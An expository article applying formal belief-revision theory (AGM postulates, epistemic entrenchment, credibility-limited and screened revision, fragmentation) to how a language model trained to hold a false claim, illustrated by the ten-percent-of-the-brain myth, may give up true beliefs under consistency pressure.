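# How consistency pressure spreads an entrenched falsehood through a model's beliefs

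## Belief revision, entrenchment and what it means for a model to hold a false claim

Belief revision is the study of how a body of beliefs should change when a belief is added or removed. Philosophers and computer scientists have treated it as a distinct subject since the mid-1980s, mostly considering believers who learn something new and try to accommodate it. A more troubling case is a believer who refuses to give up a false belief while also trying to avoid contradiction.

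Suppose a traveller is convinced that the last train home leaves at midnight, when it actually leaves at eleven. The platform timetable says eleven, so the traveller decides that it is out of date. The ticket clerk also says eleven, so the traveller decides that the clerk must be new to the job. The traveller has now given up two true beliefs, that the timetable is current and that the clerk knows the schedule, and the reasoning is sound given the belief in a midnight train. The traveller could instead have dropped that belief, or kept believing both it and the timetable without ever comparing them, as people often do.

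Large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it, can end up in the traveller's position. Training can make a model keep a false claim (the held claim, or *f*). Developers may also put the model under consistency pressure, meaning any training objective, prompt or solver (a separate program that searches for a set of answers free of conflict) that rewards answers which do not contradict one another. The model then either gives up truths that conflict with *f*, gives up *f*, or holds both. Logical spread means the changes in other beliefs that follow from accepting *f* and staying consistent.

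### The web of belief

The idea that beliefs are tested together is older than the mathematics of belief revision. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. Quine compared human knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. When experience conflicts with the fabric, some beliefs must change, but logic leaves much of the choice open. Quine concluded that a person can hold any statement true, whatever happens, by making drastic enough adjustments elsewhere. He thought that people in practice disturb the system as little as they can, and in later work he narrowed the thesis from the whole of science to clusters of sentences just large enough to imply something observable.

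*The Web of Belief* (1978), by Quine and J. S. Ullian, illustrates belief revision with a murder that has three suspects. Abbott's alibi is supported by the register of a respectable hotel, Babbitt's by a brother-in-law, and Cabot's only by Cabot's own word. So the detective believes (1) that Abbott did not do it, (2) that Babbitt did not, and (3) that one of the three did. Television footage then shows Cabot at a ski meet, which adds (4), that Cabot did not do it. The four beliefs cannot all be true. The hotel register and the footage are strong evidence for (1) and (4), so the weak points are (2), since the brother-in-law may be lying, and (3), since a fourth person may have stood to gain. Dropping (2) also means dropping the belief that the brother-in-law told the truth, and dropping (3) also means dropping the belief that nobody else had a motive. Quine and Ullian recommend suspending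 judgement on both (2) and (3) because the evidence is so thin.

In a variation of the story, Babbitt is guilty, but the detective is Babbitt's friend and cannot give up (2). Because (1) and (4) are so well supported, the detective gives up (3) instead and looks for a fourth suspect who does not exist. Keeping the false belief has led the detective to give up a true one, and (3) was a reasonable choice because it was the weakest belief still available.

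Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, described the same mechanism in liars in the 2008 essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*. Someone who falsely claims to have been on a business trip has to invent a secret negotiation when asked what the trip was about, and then has to keep the questioner from ringing the boss. Yudkowsky does not think this always happens ("Not all lies spin out of control"), but several readers replied that even the qualified version overstates how closely facts are connected. One challenged the essay's example of a pebble from which a good enough mind could work out the laws of physics. Electrical forces hold a pebble together, the reader replied, so the same pebble might exist under a quite different law of gravity. The objection also applies to false beliefs, because how far one spreads depends on how many other beliefs actually bear on it. However,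 a liar still knows the true version and only has to manage what other people hear, while a sincere believer has no true version to go back to.

### The AGM theory

In 1985 the logicians Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory that still forms the core of the field, known by their initials as AGM. It describes an idealised agent whose beliefs make up a belief set *K*, a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. If Cn(*A*) stands for all the logical consequences of a set *A*, then *K* = Cn(*K*). The agent believes *p* when *p* is in *K*, disbelieves *p* when the negation ¬*p* is in *K*, and suspends judgement when neither is. Three operations change a belief set, in the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006):

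- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and removes nothing, so that *K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, gives up *p* without accepting its denial.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, accepts *p* and gives up enough old beliefs to stay consistent.

Six basic postulates govern revision, and three of them matter most when the new sentence is false. Success requires that *p* is in *K* ∗ *p*, so the agent accepts any new sentence. Consistency requires that *K* ∗ *p* contains no contradiction unless *p* is itself contradictory. Under vacuity, if ¬*p* was not in *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* is just *K* + *p*. An agent that accepts a false claim on which it had no opinion therefore keeps all its old beliefs and adds the claim and its consequences, some of which may be false. It gives up old beliefs only if it already believed the contrary. None of these conditions mentions truth, so they treat false sentences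 the same way as true ones.

Critics attack the success postulate most, since a sensible person refuses to believe some things whoever asserts them. One repair is Makinson's screened revision, which protects a core set of beliefs. The agent rejects any new sentence that conflicts with the core and accepts the others without giving up any core belief. Revision with success and screened revision are both useful for describing a held claim *f*, but at different stages. While training is putting *f* into a model, *f* is the new sentence and success describes what the trainer wants. If training then also protects *f* against correction, *f* behaves like a core belief, and the model accepts later truths only if they are consistent with it.

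Two equations tie the operations together. The Levi identity, after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

First give up the denial of *p*, then add *p*. The second step is mechanical, so all the difficult choices sit in the first. The Harper identity, after William Harper, runs the other way, and Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision I*, gives it alongside Levi's:

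*K* ÷ *p* = *K* ∩ (*K* ∗ ¬*p*)

The beliefs that remain after an agent gives up *p* are the old beliefs it would keep if it revised to accept that *p* is false. Each operation can therefore be defined in terms of the other, but neither identity settles which beliefs the agent gives up. An agent who has to give up "*p* and *q*" must drop at least one of *p* and *q*, and the postulates leave open which.

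### Entrenchment

*Revisions of Knowledge Systems Using Epistemic Entrenchment* (Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1988) ranks sentences by entrenchment, which is how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Here *p* ≤ *q* means that *p* is at most as entrenched as *q*, and *p* < *q* means that *q* is strictly more entrenched. The ranking must meet five conditions.

| Condition | Statement | Reading |
|---|---|---|
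| Transitivity | If *p* ≤ *q* and *q* ≤ *r*, then *p* ≤ *r* | The ranking contains no loops of strict preference. |
| Dominance | If *p* implies *q*, then *p* ≤ *q* | A consequence is at least as hard to give up as whatever implies it, because losing the consequence means losing its source. |
| Conjunctiveness | *p* ≤ (*p* ∧ *q*) or *q* ≤ (*p* ∧ *q*) | "*p* and *q*" is as hard to give up as the weaker of the two. |
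| Minimality | If *K* is consistent, *p* is outside *K* exactly when *p* ≤ *q* for every *q* | Sentences the agent does not believe sit at the bottom. |
| Maximality | If *q* ≤ *p* for every *q*, then *p* is a logical truth | Only logical truths sit at the top. |

The rule for what survives is then short. Huber writes it, in slightly different symbols, as

*K* ∗ *p* = Cn({*q* : ¬*p* < *q*} ∪ {*p*})

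To revise its beliefs by *p*, the agent keeps every belief ranked strictly above the denial of *p* (¬*p*), discards the rest, adds *p*, and then adds whatever follows from the result. If the agent never believed ¬*p*, then ¬*p* is at the very bottom of the ranking, so the agent keeps all its old beliefs, as vacuity requires.

Huber gives the example of Sophia, who believes, in rising order of entrenchment, that it will be sunny on Wednesday, that it will rain on Tuesday, and that weather forecasts are always reliable. She then learns that the forecast is for rain on both days, so she can't keep believing both that Wednesday will be sunny and that forecasts are always reliable. She gives up the less entrenched belief and concludes that Wednesday will not be sunny. If she were instead surer of a sunny Wednesday than of the forecasts, the same rule and evidence would lead her to conclude that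 forecasts are not always reliable. If forecasts are in fact always reliable and Wednesday will be rainy, her false belief about Wednesday would then have displaced her true belief about forecasts.

When training forces *f* into a model that believed the truth, ¬*f*, the cut falls at ¬*f*. The more firmly the model held that truth, the higher the cut and the fewer beliefs stand above it. On this account, a falsehood about an obscure village should put few of the model's other beliefs at risk, while one that contradicts something the model was very sure of should put many at risk.

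Some beliefs below the cut come back in the last step as consequences of what remains. Booth's *The lexicographic closure as a revision process* uses an equivalent test, by which, for any *f* that is not itself contradictory, the agent ends up believing *q* exactly when the conditional "if *f*, then *q*" is more entrenched than ¬*f*. Suppose, in the railway station example, that someone who knows the last train leaves at eleven is made to accept that it leaves at midnight. "If the last train leaves at midnight, London is in England" is as entrenched as the belief that London is in England, so that belief can return. "If the last train leaves at midnight, the timetable is current" fails the test because the timetable gives eleven, so the belief that the timetable is current is lost. Working out the logical spread of a real misconception, such as the idea that people use ten percent of their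 brains, means applying this test to each related belief in turn.

The five conditions do not guarantee a sensible ranking. An agent could rank all its beliefs equally, apart from logical truths. If it then accepted a sentence that contradicted its beliefs, it would keep only that sentence and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this wholesale forgetting as an example of what the AGM postulates allow. It also describes later work that adds a requirement of relevance, for instance that a change should not affect parts of the belief set that share no vocabulary with the new sentence. Losses with no logical connection to the held claim are collateral change. Plain AGM neither predicts these losses nor rules them out, so something other than the logic must explain them when they occur in a trained model.

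### Popular claims and entrenched claims

A claim is popular when people assert it often, whether in a model's training text or among the people who rate its answers. It is entrenched when it is hard to give up. The two are easy to confuse because the false beliefs that come to mind first tend to be both.

Many popular claims are weakly entrenched. Someone who has repeated for years that bats are blind may drop the claim at the first correction, because none of their other beliefs depend on it. Other claims are deeply entrenched but rarely stated. The statement that people who died in 1750 never used a telephone appears in very few texts, yet giving it up would mean rewriting a good deal of history. Gärdenfors originally based entrenchment on how useful a belief is in inquiry and how much it explains, not on how often it is stated, so a law of nature normally outranks a single observation.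 Quine and Ullian similarly distinguish what causes a belief from what supports it, and one of their examples of a cause that is not evidence is a catchy advertising jingle.

Whether repetition in training text entrenches a claim in a language model is an open empirical question. Repetition might instead only teach the model to produce the claim fluently, and the model might drop it as soon as it conflicts with other beliefs. The theory predicts that consistency pressure should remove a claim that is merely frequent, because the surrounding true beliefs are more entrenched, but should change those beliefs to fit a claim that is itself entrenched.

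Entrenchment also differs from credence, the degree of belief that philosophers express as a probability. If two independent claims each have a credence of 0.9, their conjunction has a credence of 0.81, lower than either. Under conjunctiveness, however, the conjunction is exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched claim. A high probability of answering "yes" is therefore at best indirect evidence that a claim will survive a conflict, and getting direct evidence requires creating the conflict.

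### What "belief" means for a language model

Quine and Ullian treat belief as a disposition that shows itself when the occasion arises. Someone who believes that Hannibal crossed the Alps is disposed, among other things, to say yes when asked. Someone who believes that frozen food thaws on the table will leave it there only when they want it thawed. Researchers can check for similar dispositions in a model by testing whether it gives the same answer however they word the question, and whether it relies on the claim when working out something else. They can also use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, which can indicate whether the model represents a sentence as true. A model may pass one check and fail another. It might assert *f* whenever someone asks about it directly but still reason as if *f* were false, and it would be odd to call that a firmly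 held belief. For a model to hold a claim in the full sense, it should pass all three checks.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to put a number on the first kind of evidence. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probability it gives to every form of assent, as(*p*), and to every form of dissent, ds(*p*). The credence is the share that goes to assent:

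cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

If 60 percent of the probability falls on assent, 20 percent on dissent and the rest on evasions, the credence is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. In practice, counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough. The measure also allows a simple test of coherence, because the credences in *p* and not-*p* should sum to one. Hofweber and colleagues restrict the measure to revealed belief and accept that it fails for a model that has learned to lie.

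Hofweber and colleagues' larger question is whether anyone should expect a language model to be consistent. They argue that belief differs from other mental states that represent the world because truth is its standard of correctness. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, I have made no mistake, but if I believe it, my belief is defective because it is false. A pretrained model has only learned to predict how text continues, so on their account its internal states are correct when they help it match the text. An accurate inner picture of the world would matter only as an aid to prediction, and a false picture that predicted better would be preferable. These states are therefore not beliefs, and because the text is full of contradictions, requiring consistency would interfere with prediction. They argue that people are in a different position because the world they learn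 from contains no contradictions.

Further training can change this. Most publicly used models have undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. If the raters reward truthfulness, training selects internal states partly because they help produce true answers. Truth then becomes part of what those states are for, so they can count as beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so the norm of consistency applies. Hofweber and colleagues allow other routes to the same result, such as connecting a model to a camera or training it on text that someone deliberately selected for being true, though text that merely happens to be true would not be enough.

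The argument is weak where it moves from rewarding truthfulness to aiming at truth. A sceptic can answer that the ratings only change which text the model assigns high probability, and that its states still serve prediction, now of a different kind of text. Hofweber and colleagues raise a second difficulty, that raters reward what they believe to be true, but leave it for later work. This difficulty is central to the present problem, because if most raters share a misconception, the training that is supposed to give a model beliefs also gives it that false one. The norm of consistency then applies to a set of beliefs that already includes *f*.

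A norm of consistency is also different from a pressure towards it, since a model can be subject to the norm and still be inconsistent. Hofweber and colleagues contrast a toaster, to which no norms of rationality apply, with a person who holds contradictory beliefs and so violates norms that do apply. A training objective that penalises contradictions will change a purely pretrained model's answers whether or not the model ought to be consistent, so the experiments can go ahead without settling the philosophical question. That question does affect how to describe the result, and a further dispute underlies it, over whether a language model is one believer at all or a simulator of many speakers who disagree.

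### Where the idealisation fails

No real model has a belief set, because a belief set is infinite and contains every logical consequence of its members. Levi interpreted a belief set as what an agent is committed to believing, which is usually far more than the agent actually believes. That is the right way to read AGM here. Given a ranking, AGM yields the beliefs that a model which accepts *f* would have to change to be consistent. The model may not make those changes, and may affirm *f* without ever drawing the obvious conclusion.

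Contradiction is the harder problem, because AGM in its original form cannot describe a model that affirms *f* under one wording and denies it under another. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the only inconsistent belief set is the one containing every sentence in the language. A model that contradicts itself about *f* does not affirm every sentence, and will still give the right capital of France, for example. This limitation matters here because holding both *f* and its negation is one of the three outcomes in question.

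Belief bases describe a language model more closely than belief sets do. A belief base is a set of sentences that the agent holds in their own right, without all their consequences, and two bases can be inconsistent in different ways. Two bases can also have the same consequences but change differently when revised, a difference that belief sets hide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *p* is "the Liberal Party will support the proposal" and *q* is "Ms Smith, a Liberal member, will vote for it". Abe's basic beliefs are *p* and *q*, while Bob's are *p* and "*p* if and only if *q*", so they give the same answers about the party and Ms Smith. When both learn that the party will oppose the proposal, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it. Two language models could likewise agree on every question a tester thinks to ask, but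 give different answers after the same false claim is added to each, because one had stored a connection where the other had stored two separate facts.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) surveys the practical complaints about AGM. Computing an AGM revision is in general co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The theory also offers little guidance on where the ranking comes from. A single fixed ranking may misrepresent an agent whose beliefs vary in importance with context, as may well be true of a model whose answers depend on the prompt. The original postulates barely constrain how a second revision should depend on the first, which is a serious gap for systems trained in many rounds.

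People's beliefs are not logically closed either. Quine and Ullian observe that a person can keep assenting to sentences that contradict each other because the inconsistency is not always obvious, and that the person has to choose between them only once somebody notices it. The same holds for a model under consistency pressure. A solver that compares ten answers can act on conflicts among those ten, but a contradiction between two answers it never compares can remain.

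## A worked example: the claim that people use ten percent of their brains

Many people believe that humans use only ten percent of their brains. The claim is false, and it conflicts with things that a model will also have picked up from ordinary text about neuroscience. Four sentences are enough to set up the conflict and work out by hand which beliefs have to change:

- *f*: people use only ten percent of their brains.
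- *b*: brain scans measure activity correctly.
- *c*: scans can be relied on to locate seizures.
- *e*: scans show activity throughout the brain.

Two background laws connect these sentences. The first is that *f*, *b* and *e* cannot all be true, because if accurate scans show activity throughout the brain, people use much more than a tenth of it. The second is that *c* requires *b*, because a scan that measures activity wrongly can't reliably show where a seizure starts. The example treats both laws as fixed, though someone could question either, for example by arguing that an active region isn't necessarily doing anything useful. In AGM, treating the laws as fixed means building them into the consequence operation Cn, so from here on "implies" means "implies, given the two laws".

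Suppose a model holds *f*, *b* and *c*. Since *f* and *b* together rule out *e*, it also believes that *e* is false. Then it learns *e*, perhaps from a radiology textbook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to list the model's options, kernel contraction, which finds every minimal set of beliefs that produces the contradiction and removes at least one member of each. The sets here are {*f*, *b*, *e*} and {*f*, *c*, *e*}, so the model can break both by giving up *f*, *e*, or both *b* and *c*. AGM's success postulate requires the model to accept what it learns, so it can't give up *e*. It must therefore give up either *f*, which is false, or both *b* and *c*, which are true.

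### Inheritance

Suppose the model keeps *f*. It must then also keep everything that *f* implies, such as "most of the brain goes unused" and "nobody uses half of their brain". This follows in one step from the dominance condition on entrenchment:

If *f* implies *q*, then *f* ≤ *q*.

Correcting one of these consequences therefore cannot work by itself. To stop believing that most of the brain goes unused, the model has to stop believing *f*. The same is true of any true consequences of *f*, such as "people use some of their brains".

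Lau, ter Hofstede and Bruza, in *Applying Maxi-adjustment to Adaptive Information Filtering Agents*, give an example of inheritance in a program that learns which web pages a user wants to see. The program ranks its beliefs about the user between 0 and 1. It has already learned, with a rank of 0.785, that the user does not want pages about sculpture. It then learns, with a rank of 0.856, that the user does not want pages about art. Someone has told the program that sculpture is a kind of art, so the belief about sculpture now follows from the belief about art. Its rank rises to 0.856, although the program has seen no new page about sculpture.

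Most of the interesting consequences of a misconception also depend on a second belief. For example, someone might conclude from *f* and "a person can lose an unused part of the brain without harm" that most brain injuries are harmless. This conclusion must be at least as entrenched as the conjunction of its two premises, which by conjunctiveness is only as entrenched as the weaker one. If the model holds the second premise weakly, it can keep *f*, drop that premise and avoid the conclusion. So anything *f* implies by itself must be at least as entrenched as *f*, but a consequence that also depends on other beliefs is guaranteed only the entrenchment of its weakest premise.

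### Displacement

Inheritance also explains how *f* can push out a true belief. Because *f* and *b* rule out *e*, *f* on its own implies the conditional "if *e*, then not *b*", written *e* → ¬*b*. If scans show activity throughout the brain, in other words, the scans must be wrong. By dominance, this conditional is at least as entrenched as *f*:

*f* ≤ (*e* → ¬*b*)

The model already believed this conditional but drew no conclusion from it, because it believed *e* was false. Once the model comes to believe *e*, the conditional becomes an argument against the scans.

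Whether the argument succeeds depends on what stands against it. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, give the rule for what an agent believes after a revision as a comparison between two conditionals. After learning *e*, which is not itself contradictory, the agent believes *b* exactly when

(*e* → ¬*b*) < (*e* → *b*)

The left-hand side is at least as entrenched as *f*. So *b* can survive only if "if *e*, then *b*" is strictly more entrenched than *f*. Suppose it is less entrenched than *f*. Then

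(*e* → *b*) < *f* ≤ (*e* → ¬*b*)

and the same rule, applied to ¬*b*, makes the model believe that scans do not measure activity correctly. Since *c* requires *b*, it also comes to believe that scans cannot be relied on to locate seizures. That is a belief about medicine with practical consequences, and nobody mentioned seizures at any point.

The belief *f* itself survives in this case. The sentence ¬*e* is equivalent to the conjunction of the two conditionals, so it is only as entrenched as the less entrenched of them, *e* → *b*, which ranks below *f*. An AGM agent that learns *e* keeps every belief ranked strictly above ¬*e*, so it keeps *f*.

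If *e* → *b* and *f* rank equally, the model stops believing *b*. It then believes ¬*b* if *e* → ¬*b* ranks strictly above *f*, and otherwise suspends judgement. Even if *e* → *b* ranks above *f*, the model may stop believing *b*, because it may have some other reason to think that accurate scans would not show activity everywhere.

The deciding sentence is the conditional "if *e*, then *b*", not *b* itself. Because *b* implies the conditional, the conditional is at least as entrenched as *b*, and it may be much more so. If a model trusts scans because engineers have checked them against electrodes placed inside the brain, a surprising scan doesn't affect those checks, so the conditional is firm. If the model trusts scans only because a magazine article reported that they had confirmed the ten percent claim, a scan that shows activity everywhere undermines its only reason for trusting them,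 and the conditional has little support.

Giving up *b* to save *f* is a familiar move in the philosophy of science, where people explain a failed prediction by blaming an "auxiliary hypothesis", such as the accuracy of an instrument. Papakonstantinou and Lagnado, in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*, argue that human resistance to changing beliefs is often rational because changing one belief means adjusting connected beliefs, and people balance coherence and accuracy against the effort of working this out. The derivation above supports part of that view, since an agent that blames the scanner has made no logical mistake. But that choice is rational only relative to the ranking the agent started with, and the derivation doesn't require that ranking to come from good evidence.

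### Strongest violation or total violations

Suppose the false belief *f* has strength 3, and the true beliefs *b* and *c* each have strength 2. These numbers alone don't determine whether *f* wins as the strongest single belief or loses to *b* and *c* together. An entrenchment ordering has to rank every sentence in the language, including compound ones like "if *e*, then *b*", and there is more than one reasonable way to extend the three numbers to the rest.

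A convenient method is to rank possible worlds, which are complete assignments of true and false to the four sentences. Rens (2015) explains this plainly in *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination*. Each world gets a whole number, with lower numbers for more plausible worlds. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds ranked 0, and when it learns something new, it moves to the most plausible worlds in which the new sentence is true. The entrenchment of a sentence is the rank of the most plausible world in which it is false, since the agent would have to move to a world of that rank to give the sentence up.

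The two laws leave only four worlds in which *e* is true. The table scores each by the strongest belief it violates and by the total strength of all the beliefs it violates.

| World (*e* true in each) | Beliefs violated | Strongest violation | Sum of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* true, *b* false, *c* false | *b*, *c* | 2 | 4 |
| *f* false, *b* true, *c* true | *f* | 3 | 3 |
| *f* false, *b* true, *c* false | *f*, *c* | 3 | 5 |
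| *f* false, *b* false, *c* false | *f*, *b*, *c* | 3 | 7 |

The two scoring methods select different worlds from the same beliefs, strengths, laws and evidence. Under strongest-violation scoring, the world at the top is best, with a penalty of 2. The model keeps the ten percent claim but now holds that scans are inaccurate and useless for locating seizures. Under additive scoring, that world has a penalty of 4, and the next one down is best, with a penalty of 3. The model drops the ten percent claim and keeps the true beliefs that scans are accurate and useful for locating seizures.

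The displacement result gives the same answers. The strongest violation and the sum both give *f* and "if *e*, then not *b*" an entrenchment of 3. But "if *e*, then *b*" gets 2 from the strongest violation, which puts it below *f*, and 4 from the sum, which puts it above *f*.

*Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1992) contains both ways of scoring, in a more elaborate form that works with if-then rules. It treats ranks as orders of magnitude of improbability. If each step up the ranking means roughly "ten times less likely", a belief of strength 2 has about a one in a hundred chance of being wrong, and a belief of strength 3 about one in a thousand. If two beliefs of strength 2 fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is about one in ten thousand, which is rank 4. The argument for additive scoring is that adding ranks corresponds to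 multiplying probabilities.

Goldszmidt and Pearl point out that when two observations each support a conclusion, their strongest-violation system assigns the conclusion only as much confidence as the better observation warrants, even if the two are independent and should reinforce each other. But the system can compute its rankings with a number of logical checks that grows only polynomially with the number of rules, while the additive version is NP-hard even for a very simple class of rules.

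But the argument for adding assumes that the beliefs are independent, which is doubtful in the brain example. *c* requires *b*, so if *b* is false, *c* must be false too. Counting 2 for losing *b* and another 2 for losing *c* might therefore count one failure twice, depending on why the model believes *c*. If it believes that scans can locate seizures only because it believes that scans are accurate, then *c* has no weight of its own, losing both beliefs should count as 2, and the falsehood outweighs them. If it has instead read about hundreds of operations in which surgeons found the seizure where the scan had placed it, that record is separate evidence, which also supports *b*, and a total of 4 is reasonable. With *f* at 3 and *b* at 2, the truths outweigh the falsehood once *c* adds more than 1 of its own.

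AGM requires neither kind of scoring. Its conditions fix the rank of a conjunction but leave the rank of a disjunction largely open. "*b* or *c*" must be at least as entrenched as each of *b* and *c*, but it can be far more entrenched than either, since an agent could be moderately sure of each and very sure that they are not both wrong. Strongest-violation scoring gives "*b* or *c*" the lowest rank allowed, which is 2. Additive scoring gives it 4, and other orderings could give it 3 or 50. In the brain example, *c* requires *b*, so "*b* or *c*" is true exactly when *b* is, and the rank of *b* itself is therefore open in the same way. The 2 attached to *b* at the start was only the weight of *b* alone. Its actual entrenchment is either 2 or 4, depending on whether the scoring adds the weight of the beliefs that depend on it.

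The difference matters more as the number of beliefs grows. Ten separately supported beliefs of strength 2 that all require *b* would raise its entrenchment to 22 under additive scoring, and an isolated misconception of strength 3 would lose. Under strongest-violation scoring, the entrenchment of *b* would stay at 2 however many such beliefs there were, and *f* would still win. Other beliefs can also depend on a falsehood. Suppose the model also believes, with a strength of 2, that mental exercises can unlock the unused ninety percent. That belief requires *f*, so under additive scoring the penalty for giving up *f* is now 5, against 4 for giving up *b* and *c*, and the falsehood wins under both methods. On the additive view, a misconception that supports a self-help industry is more dangerous than an equally popular one that no other beliefs depend on.

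Strongest-violation scoring also changes beliefs that have nothing to do with brains. Suppose the model believes, with a strength of 2, that Canberra is the capital of Australia. After it learns *e*, the best available world already violates beliefs of strength 2. An otherwise identical world in which Canberra is not the capital also scores 2, because only the strongest violation counts. The two worlds tie, so the model stops believing that Canberra is the capital. The scoring alone produces this collateral change. Additive scoring avoids it, because the second world would score 6 and the first 4. Maxi-adjustment, the method that Lau and colleagues use in their filtering program, also avoids it. It treats beliefs as independent unless logic connects them and removes only those that help to derive the contradiction. It would still remove both *b* and *c*, because either one, combined with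 *f*, implies that *e* is false.

### Protecting a claim from all evidence

Enough true beliefs can outweigh *f* when its strength is 3. Training might instead make a model keep *f* whatever it learns. AGM cannot describe this, because it allows only logical truths and anything built into Cn, like the two laws here, to be unrevisable.

The reason is a conflict between two postulates. If *f* is not a logical truth, its denial ¬*f* is consistent, and the agent might later learn ¬*f*. The success postulate then requires the agent to accept ¬*f*, and the consistency postulate requires it to give up *f*. The maximality condition on entrenchment sets the same limit by allowing only logical truths at the top of the ranking. Placing *f* there would break the standard rule for revision. Under that rule, an agent that learns ¬*f* should believe a sentence *q* only if "if ¬*f*, then *q*" is more entrenched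 than "if ¬*f*, then not *q*". But *f* implies both conditionals, so both are at the top and neither is more entrenched. No sentence passes the test, so the agent would believe nothing, not even logical truths.

Hansson and colleagues repair this by dropping maximality and adding an exception. If the denial of the new sentence is at the top of the ranking, the agent leaves its belief set unchanged. Factual claims can then be ranked at the top, and the agent ignores any direct contradiction of them.

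How entrenched a claim becomes can also depend on the method of revision. Almeida and Casals observe that new information in AGM overrides old beliefs when it arrives but has no special status afterwards, so the next input can remove it. They describe an alternative, radical revision, that makes a new belief permanent by excluding every world in which it is false. In the brain example, that amounts to giving *f* infinite strength. The model then keeps *f* and gives up *b* and *c* under both strongest-violation and additive scoring, because every world without *f* is excluded.

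Makinson's screened revision, which has a protected core of beliefs, gives a similar result. If *f* is in the core, the model has to give up *b* or *e*, and which one it gives up depends on what else is in the core. If the core contains only *f*, the scan results are consistent with it, because the scans might be wrong. The model then accepts *e* and must conclude that *b* and *c* are false, however strongly it held them. If the core contains both *f* and *b*, the scan results contradict it. The model then rejects *e* and keeps its trust in scans, including their use for locating seizures.

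With only *f* in the core, the model's beliefs also depend on the order in which it receives information. Suppose it has accepted *e* and given up *b*, and then receives good evidence that scans are accurate. Because *b* is consistent with *f*, the model accepts it, and *f* and *b* together force it to give up *e*. If it receives *e* again, it drops *b* again. It can therefore hold whichever truth it received last, but never both. If the two are presented as a single statement, "accurate scans show activity throughout the brain", the model rejects the whole statement because it implies that *f* is false. It then keeps its previous beliefs, which at the outset included *b* and *c*. The complete argument against the ten percent claim therefore changes none of the model's beliefs, while half of it would have made the model give up two truths.

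#### Refusing a denial is not the same as keeping the claim

Credibility-limited revision, which Hansson and colleagues developed, is more general. It starts from a set *C* of sentences that the agent finds credible and an ordinary AGM revision ∗, and it combines them in the simplest possible way:

*K* ∘ *p* = *K* ∗ *p* if *p* is in *C*, and *K* ∘ *p* = *K* otherwise

The agent revises its beliefs normally when it receives a credible sentence and ignores any other sentence. One way to choose *C*, the set of credible sentences, is to fix a set of core beliefs and include every sentence consistent with them. If *f* is the core, "people use all of their brains" is not credible, so the agent ignores it.

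This does not fully protect *f*. The scan results are credible, since *f* alone does not rule them out, so the agent revises by *e* in the ordinary way. If that revision uses additive scoring, with the strengths of 3, 2 and 2, the agent gives up *f*. It concludes from evidence it accepts that *f* is false, although it would have rejected that claim if told it directly. Hansson and colleagues block this with a further postulate, strong regularity, which requires every revised belief set to contain each sentence whose denial is not credible. Since ¬*f* is not credible, every revised belief set must contain *f*. Their entrenchment-based construction, with factual claims allowed at the top, satisfies strong regularity automatically.

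This distinction applies to trained models. Suppose developers or biased raters reward a model for disagreeing whenever a user denies the ten percent claim. The model may learn to reject the denial without learning to defend the claim against indirect evidence. A tester could check whether the model has learned both by giving it *e* and *b* and asking what follows, but not by only asking "Is it true that people use ten percent of their brains?" or only telling it that they don't.

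Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, question another feature of core beliefs. In that scheme, if a sentence is credible, so is everything it implies. An agent that rejects a sentence must therefore also reject any longer statement that contains it, even one that adds an explanation. Booth and Varzinczak think this is too strict. If someone says that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today, a listener may well not believe it, but may accept it after also hearing that the King visited a local school. Their theory allows an agent to reject a claim alone but accept it together with an explanation. They reserve the term "irreconcilable" for sentences that would destabilise the agent's beliefs no matter what was added to them.

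For the ten percent claim, the corresponding experiment would compare a bare correction with one that also explains how the misconception arose and why it spread. If only the correction with the explanation works, the model's resistance is of the kind Booth and Varzinczak describe. If no explanation makes a difference, *f* is behaving like a genuine core belief.

### Fragmentation

The example so far has assumed that the model keeps its beliefs in one place, so that *f*, *b* and *e* are eventually considered together. The philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both argued that people often don't keep their beliefs this way. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs are inconsistent, and in classical logic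 everything follows from an inconsistency, but Lewis did not believe everything. He explained that his beliefs had been in separate fragments, each of which was consistent and guided what he did in some situations. No fragment contained all three beliefs. Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), similarly allowed that a person can be in several coherent belief states at once, which govern behaviour in different contexts.

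In this example, a model might have one fragment for trivia, which contains *f*, and another for medicine, which contains *b*, *c* and *e*, and therefore also ¬*f*. The model gives the ten percent claim when asked for a surprising fact about the brain, but when asked how a neurologist interprets a scan, it gives a correct answer that is incompatible with the claim. The inheritance and displacement results still hold within each fragment. If someone mentions the scan results in a conversation about trivia, the trivia fragment may come to include the belief that scans are unreliable. That belief stays in the trivia fragment and doesn't affect the model's medical advice.

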